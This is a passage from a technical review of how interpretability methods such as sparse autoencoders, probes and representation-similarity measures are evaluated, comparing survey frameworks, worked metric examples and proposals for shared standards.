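Even when researchers know the labels, the network may use concepts that are not on their list. An SAE that correctly describes those concepts could score badly.

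### Measures that compare two networks

Researchers had already found similar problems in measures of how alike two networks' representations are. These measures compare the activations of two layers, or two networks, on the same inputs and give one number. They are used to study, for example, whether networks trained from different seeds learn the same thing. Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, proposed that such a measure should be sensitive to changes that affect what a network can do and insensitive to changes that don't.

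They tested three measures. Centered kernel alignment (CKA) compares which inputs each network represents similarly. Projection-weighted canonical correlation analysis (PWCCA) finds pairs of directions, one in each network, along which the activations are correlated. The orthogonal Procrustes distance rotates one set of activations to fit the other as closely as possible and measures the remaining difference.

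To test sensitivity, Ding and colleagues deleted principal components from the last layer of BERT, starting with those with the least variance. They counted a change as detected once it exceeded the normal distance between two networks trained from different seeds.

| Measure | Components deleted before detection (%) | Probe accuracy at that point (%) |
|---|---|---|
| PWCCA | 55 | 75 |
| Orthogonal Procrustes | 85 | 70 |
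| CKA | 97 | 63 |

The probe, which classified film reviews as positive or negative, was 80% accurate before any deletion, compared with 50% for guessing. Deletion removed more than half of this advantage, but CKA, a popular measure, did not detect the loss.

When two representations vary along the same directions, their CKA score is the cosine similarity between their lists of variances. Suppose a representation has variances of 100 and 9 along two directions, and someone deletes the second direction. The CKA score between the original (100, 9) and the edited version (100, 0) is 0.996, close to the maximum of 1, even if the deleted direction held all the information the probe used.

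PWCCA had the opposite fault of being too sensitive to the random seed. It rated the seventh layers of two networks that differed only in their seed as further apart than the seventh layer and any other layer of the same network. But not all of this sensitivity was a mistake. Among 100 copies of BERT fine-tuned with different seeds, accuracy on one set of misleading sentences ranged from 0 to nearly 60%. PWCCA tracked these differences in accuracy better than CKA did, with a rank correlation of 0.57 compared with 0.46. On harder tests of unfamiliar data, none of the three measures had a correlation above 0.25.

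CKA can also change without any important change in the network. The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) describes work in which researchers altered several layers to produce CKA scores they had chosen in advance, while the network's behaviour stayed almost the same.

Klabunde, Wald and colleagues (2025), in *ReSi*, extended these tests to 24 measures and to networks for text, images and graphs. Some of their tests compare representations with the networks' predictions, as Ding and colleagues had done. In others, they created the differences themselves, for instance by training groups of networks with different shares of randomly assigned labels. They then checked whether a measure gave higher similarity scores to networks from the same group than to networks from different groups.

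No measure did well everywhere. CKA ranked first for language models, eighth for images and eleventh for graphs. PWCCA ordered the layers of BERT perfectly by their distance from one another but had a correlation of only 0.11 on an image network. CKA's high rank for language does not contradict the earlier result, because *ReSi* did not include a test that deletes components. A measure's reputation therefore depends heavily on which tests people have run. The ground truth in these tests is also imperfect, since two networks trained in the same way may still work differently inside.

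Ding and colleagues suggested testing other interpretability tools the same way, on networks that researchers have deliberately altered. One of their examples is a network with a backdoor that makes it misclassify certain inputs. A tool meant to explain the network's predictions should reveal the backdoor.

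## How surveys organise the criteria

Surveys agree on many of the criteria for judging explanations and representations but sort them by different principles, so the same metric can appear under different headings. Karvonen and colleagues list spurious correlation removal (SCR) as a test of disentanglement. Shu and colleagues list it under robustness, and Barez and colleagues mention its best-known task, removing gender bias, among benchmarks for causal validity. Researchers calculate the score the same way under any heading, and its failures in Chanin's audit apply regardless of how it is classified.

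### Who judges the explanation

*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) sorts evaluations by who takes part. In the most demanding kind, experts do a real task with the help of an explanation, such as doctors diagnosing patients. The baseline is how much an explanation written by a person would help them. In a less demanding kind, lay people do a simplified task, such as choosing the better of two explanations, predicting a model's output from an explanation, or saying how an input would have to change to produce a different output. The least demanding kind involves no people and uses a formal measure, such as sparsity, as a proxy.

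Almost all metrics for SAEs are proxies of this last kind. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider such proxies most appropriate once experiments with people have validated them, but also accept their use when a method is immature or when experiments on people would be unethical. By this standard, a low L0 is good evidence of readability only if someone has shown that people understand sparser descriptions better. SAEBench found that latents were often more readable at a low L0, but it used a language model to judge readability, which is itself a proxy for human judgement.

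Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest finding out which proxies work by building a large table with real tasks as rows, methods as columns and performance in the cells. Statistical analysis could then extract the factors that make an explanation useful. Filling the table would take a lot of work because every cell would need its own experiment in a real application.

### Properties, uses and training objectives

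Nauta and colleagues (2022), in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, sort by property instead. They list twelve, in three groups:

- **Content:** the explanation is true of the model (correctness), covers all of its behaviour (completeness), is the same for identical inputs (consistency) and similar for similar ones (continuity), distinguishes the outcome from alternatives (contrastivity), and uses concepts people understand (covariate complexity).
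- **Presentation:** the explanation is short, well organised and open about its uncertainty.
- **User:** the explanation is relevant to the user's needs, agrees with what people already believe (coherence), and lets the user interact with it.

They used this list to classify the evaluations in papers from twelve leading conferences between 2014 and 2020. Of the 312 papers that introduced a method, 33% offered only anecdotal evidence and 58% included a quantitative evaluation. 22% included a user study, a group that overlaps with the other two. Domain experts took part in 23% of those studies, or about 5% of all the papers. Papers most often measured only one property, and it was often coherence. Coherence is a poor choice on its own because a correct explanation of a model that reasons badly will look wrong.

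Nauta and colleagues also stress that fidelity does not measure correctness. Suppose a bank's model rejects applicants with low incomes, and a simpler model meant to explain it rejects applicants from certain postcodes. If the low-income applicants in the test data are exactly those who live in these postcodes, the two models make identical decisions, so fidelity is 100% even though the explanation is wrong. Nauta and colleagues designed their list for explanations of predictions, but *EXCODER* (2026) has adapted tests for several of the properties, including correctness and continuity, to discrete learned codes for time series.

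*Evaluation Methods for Representation Learning* (Nozawa and Sato, 2022) starts with what a representation is used for. Engineers can use it as the starting point for a new task, as a constraint that stops further training from drifting too far, or as a way to compress or plot data. They can also train a representation alongside another task to improve performance on that task. A common test for the first use is to freeze the representation and train a simple classifier on it, the same procedure as probing. A multilayer classifier that adds two points of accuracy improves an engineer's product, but Hewitt and Liang would trust its result less as evidence about the network.

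Belinkov's 2022 survey covers only probing classifiers, so it divides naturally into the parts of a probing experiment: the network, the labelled data, the property and the probe. This division helps readers locate a fault in an experiment. For example, Barez and colleagues point out that word frequency correlates with part of speech, so a probe may succeed because of its data. Readers who want to compare a probe with an SAE can't use the same division to do so.

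Shu and colleagues divide SAE metrics into structural metrics, which measure what training optimises, and functional metrics, which measure whether the result is useful. Reconstruction and sparsity are structural, while interpretability and robustness are functional. The distinction is useful because training directly improves structural scores, so good ones are unsurprising. The functional groups are less clear-cut. Robustness includes unlearning and SCR, which test whether an edit removes one thing without affecting the rest, and so are closer to disentanglement. The survey also describes RAVEL as a test of written feature descriptions, although RAVEL swaps latent values and checks the model's answers.

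### Five dimensions for mechanistic claims

Barez and colleagues proposed the most detailed of these schemes in November 2026, and they intend it for every method that studies a network's internals. Researchers can steer a model with SAEs, circuits or steering vectors, but they usually judge SAEs by reconstruction, circuits by how much behaviour they recover, and steering vectors by how much they change the output. This makes the results hard to compare even when the methods do the same job. The framework has five dimensions, and the survey suggests what to prioritise for each method.

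| Dimension | Question | Priority for an SAE | Priority for a probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution faithfulness | Do importance scores match the effects of interventions? | Scores for latents against measured effects | Importance according to the probe against measured effects |
| Completeness | How much of the behaviour do the identified parts account for? | Reconstruction and loss recovered | Coverage of the target concepts on different kinds of data |
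| Stability | Do findings survive changes that should not matter? | Matching latents across seeds | Similar results across seeds and training samples |
| Causal validity | Are the parts necessary, sufficient and specific? | All three tests on latents | Interventions on the probe's direction |
| Human interpretability | Can people understand and use the explanation? | Agreement between descriptions by people and models | A search for confounds in the training data |

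Attribution faithfulness applies to methods that assign an importance score to a component. Let a(x) be the score for input x, and let s(x) be how far the model's performance falls when researchers replace the component. Two of the metrics are

agreement = correlation between a(x) and s(x)

error = average of |a(x) − s(x)|

If the method gives scores of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 on four inputs and the real effects are 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, agreement is 1, but the average error is 0.25. The method ranks the inputs correctly but underestimates every effect by half.

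A third metric measures how much of a behaviour moves from one input to another when researchers copy the component across:

recovery = average of (score after copying − original score) / (score on the other input − original score)

Suppose a model scores 0.2 for flattery on one prompt and 0.8 on another, and copying the component from the second run into the first raises the score to 0.65. Recovery is the increase divided by the gap between the two original scores, or 0.45/0.60 = 0.75. If the two prompts instead score 0.50 and 0.52, and copying raises the first score to 0.60, recovery is 0.10/0.02 = 5, which is hard to interpret. Barez and colleagues acknowledge this problem and point to a 2026 version of the metric that stays between 0 and 1.

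Behavioural coverage, one of the completeness metrics, is the share of inputs on which replacing the components changes the score by at least a chosen threshold. A partial explanation can therefore look complete. If the threshold is 0.05 and the components contribute 0.09 to a score of 0.9 on every input, coverage is 100%, although the components account for only a tenth of the behaviour.

For human interpretability, the main metric is how much an explanation improves people's predictions of the model's behaviour on new inputs. If people are right 70% of the time with the explanation and 55% without it, the score is 0.15. Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed this as one of their tests for lay people. For SAEs, the main metric is agreement between annotators, which is a weaker test because annotators can agree on a description that is too broad.

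The priorities also show that one label can cover different quantities within a single framework. Completeness means accurate reconstruction for an SAE, but covering a range of concepts and data for a probe. Searching a probe's training data for confounds is good practice, but it tests whether the probe measures the right thing, not whether people can use the result.

The survey recommends a protocol with five steps:

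1. Choose the model, layers and behaviour, and set clear criteria for success.
2. Choose baselines, such as random directions, principal components, individual neurons and, if labels are available, supervised probes.
3. Apply the method with different random seeds and settings.
4. Measure all five dimensions.
5. Report all of them, along with failures, unexplained behaviour and comparisons with the baselines.

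The results for SAE probes and partly random SAEs support the emphasis on baselines, and partly random SAEs would be worth adding to step 2. The protocol doesn't test the metrics themselves, so a researcher could follow it exactly and still rely on a score that, like SCR, sometimes ranks better SAEs lower.

Barez and colleagues admit that their metrics are not the only correct choices and that thresholds for success may have no theoretical basis. They note that measuring everything may take too many resources in large studies, and that studies with people are slow, expensive and subjective. Results depend on the task, since a method that works for recalling facts may fail on reasoning. They call the framework a starting point for standardisation.

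### Which criteria have a place

The table compares five of the surveys on six criteria that recur in work on representations. "Named" means the survey has a heading or metric for the criterion, sometimes under another name. "Implied" means a test or remark under another heading is relevant to it.

| Criterion | Doshi-Velez and Kim | Nauta and colleagues | Nozawa and Sato | Shu and colleagues | Barez and colleagues |
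|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fidelity | Implied: people predict the model's output | Named, under completeness | Implied: compression should keep important information | Named, as reconstruction fidelity | Named, under completeness |
| Readability | Named: the purpose of the scheme | Named, in several properties | Implied: plots that people inspect | Named, as interpretability | Named, as human interpretability |
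| Causal use | Implied: causality is a separate goal | Implied by tests of correctness | Absent | Implied: edits to latents, under interpretability | Named, as causal validity |
| Disentanglement | Absent | Named, but as a type of explanation | Absent | Named, under interpretability | Implied by specificity |
| Robustness | Named, but as a separate goal | Named, as consistency and continuity | Implied: variation between training runs | Named | Named, as stability |
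| Adaptability | Absent | Absent; cost excluded | Implied: fewer labels and less computing | Implied, under robustness | Absent as a dimension |

None of the surveys gives adaptability its own category. Nozawa and Sato come closest by recommending that evaluations vary the amount of labelled data and computation, because a good representation should need less of both to reach the same performance. But they treat this as a supplement to measuring accuracy, within one of their four uses.

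Shu and colleagues count an SAE trained on a base model as robust if it still works on a chat model. An SAE that fails on new text but takes half a second to refit would therefore count as not robust, just like one that needs retraining from scratch. Nauta and colleagues exclude running time and the resources needed to construct an explanation, on the grounds that these do not directly affect its quality. Barez and colleagues discuss the burden on the evaluator, and they list transfer beyond transformers, the design behind today's language models, as an open problem. The surveys probably leave out ease of refitting because most of them evaluate an explanation of one fixed model.

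### Disagreement about faithfulness

Researchers could still measure different things under the same heading, even if every survey used the same headings. In the DCI scores for image models, completeness means that each factor depends on a single unit, which is unrelated to how much behaviour an explanation covers. Mueller and colleagues' faithfulness score for circuits measures how much behaviour a circuit preserves on its own, which is closer to what Barez and colleagues call sufficiency.

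Measures of faithfulness can also contradict each other. *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (Chan, Kong and Liang, 2022) compares four explanations of why a model rated a film review as positive, each of which scores the importance of every word. An explanation from a method called LIME ranked best of the four on the share of words someone must delete to change the model's decision, but worst on how well the model keeps its confidence when only the important words remain.

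Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, trace such conflicts to choices that the general idea of faithfulness leaves open. They rewrite eight measures in a common form:

faithfulness = A[ℓ(x, x′)]

Here x is the input and x′ is an altered version of it. The rule ℓ scores the model's response to the alteration, and A combines the scores, usually by averaging. The measures differ in which alterations they use, which responses they count as support for the explanation, and how they combine the scores.

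The eight measures fall into three groups. Two measures test whether importance scores predict how much the output changes. Three test whether disturbing the important features changes the output. The other three test whether the important features are enough to support the output, or whether disturbing the rest makes no difference.

Two of the measures apply to an explanation that picks out a few words. If s is the model's confidence in its original answer, then

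sufficiency = s(all words) − s(chosen words only)

comprehensiveness = s(all words) − s(all words except the chosen ones)

Lower sufficiency scores and higher comprehensiveness scores are better. Suppose a model's confidence that a review is positive starts at 0.1. It rises by 0.6 if the review contains "excellent", "superb" or both, and by 0.2 if it contains "funny". A review with all three words scores 0.9.

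| Chosen word | Score with only this word | Score without it | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "excellent" | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| "funny" | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.2 |

"Excellent" ranks higher on sufficiency because it supports the answer more strongly on its own. "Funny" ranks higher on comprehensiveness because "superb" makes up for the loss of "excellent". Both calculations are exact, so better measurement would not remove the disagreement. It arises because sufficiency tests whether a word is enough to support the answer, while comprehensiveness tests whether the answer depends on that word.

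To decide which metrics to trust, Chan and colleagues checked how often each one scored an explanation method's output above random importance scores. Sufficiency and comprehensiveness did best overall, but they rank the words discussed above in opposite orders, so this test cannot be enough to choose between them. Shanklin and colleagues make the general point that a reliable metric may still measure the wrong requirement.

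They argue that the choice should depend on what the explanation is for, and test this on loan refusals. US law requires lenders to tell rejected applicants the principal reasons. Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed a procedure that compares the applicant's score with that of an approved reference profile and divides the difference among factors such as credit history. The notice to the applicant then names the factors with the largest shares.

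Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together add 4 to an applicant's risk score, but neither adds anything without the other. Late payments independently add 3, and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The procedure splits the joint effect equally, so credit history and credit use get 2 each, and a notice listing the top two reasons names late payments and inquiries. But correcting either unnamed factor would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either named one. If the figure for credit use was a mistake, the applicant would have no reason to check it.

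Dividing responsibility among the factors is reasonable if the notice is meant to account for the score, but less so if it is meant to help the applicant. Ranking factors by the effect of changing each one alone can also mislead. If a penalty applies when either of two factors is bad, and both are, fixing one changes nothing, so both appear irrelevant. Because the notice explains why the applicant was refused rather than approved, Shanklin and colleagues favour a reference close to the approval threshold over an unusually strong applicant.

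Their analysis covers explanations in terms of a model's inputs, but the same choice arises when either of two latents can produce a behaviour. The importance of each latent depends on whether the researcher wants to disable the behaviour or find something that can produce it.

### Guidelines and the case for a common scheme

In *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) want the field to develop shared guidelines through continuous public review. They begin with two peer-reviewed studies that reached contradictory conclusions about the same mechanism in a network. A third study found that both were partly right, but that their experimental methods made them impossible to compare.

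In June 2026 they proposed that researchers post replications, criticisms and negative results on a shared platform, where others could respond at any time. The community would turn recurring lessons into guidelines and revise them as evidence accumulates. Software would trace each claim to the experiments and assumptions behind it, and could warn anyone following the claim if an assumption failed.

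The paper gives some example guidelines. Researchers should report results on randomly chosen data as well as favourable cases, run their method on a meaningless baseline to check that the results get worse, and repeat activation patching with several kinds of prompt. If a latent seems to represent a concept, they should check how many instances of the concept it misses and whether feature absorption is the cause.

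Lan and colleagues argue that even if practical success is enough evidence, someone still has to define success, for example what it means to steer a model well. They respond to the objection that standards discourage new ideas by saying that guidelines should be minimal, justified by evidence and open to removal. They also warn that passing a checklist can create a false sense of rigour. The platform depends on active users it does not yet have. Three of its proposers, including Lan and Barez, also worked on the five-dimension framework, so the two proposals are not independent evidence that the field wants common standards.

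The strongest reason for a common scheme is that it makes omissions visible. Among the papers that Nauta and colleagues found to include any measurement, most measured only one or two properties. Under a scheme with a row for stability, an SAE benchmark would have to report whether another seed gives the same latents or leave the row empty. Researchers would also find it harder to report only their best metric.

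The objection that a common scheme hides differences of purpose is strongest when researchers use the scheme to rank methods. Barez and colleagues say that strong methods should perform well on all five dimensions. But a probe meant only to warn of dangerous behaviour does not have to read a direction that the network uses, so a low score for causal validity should not count against it. The same score would be decisive against a claim about how the network produces the behaviour.

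A common scheme is therefore better suited to reporting results than to ranking methods. The first step of the protocol already requires researchers to name the model, the layers and the behaviour. They could also state what the result is for and which claim it should support, so that readers know which of the five scores matter. Publishing the exact formula beside each label would make clear what was measured, since a faithfulness score of 0.8 could refer to any of several quantities.
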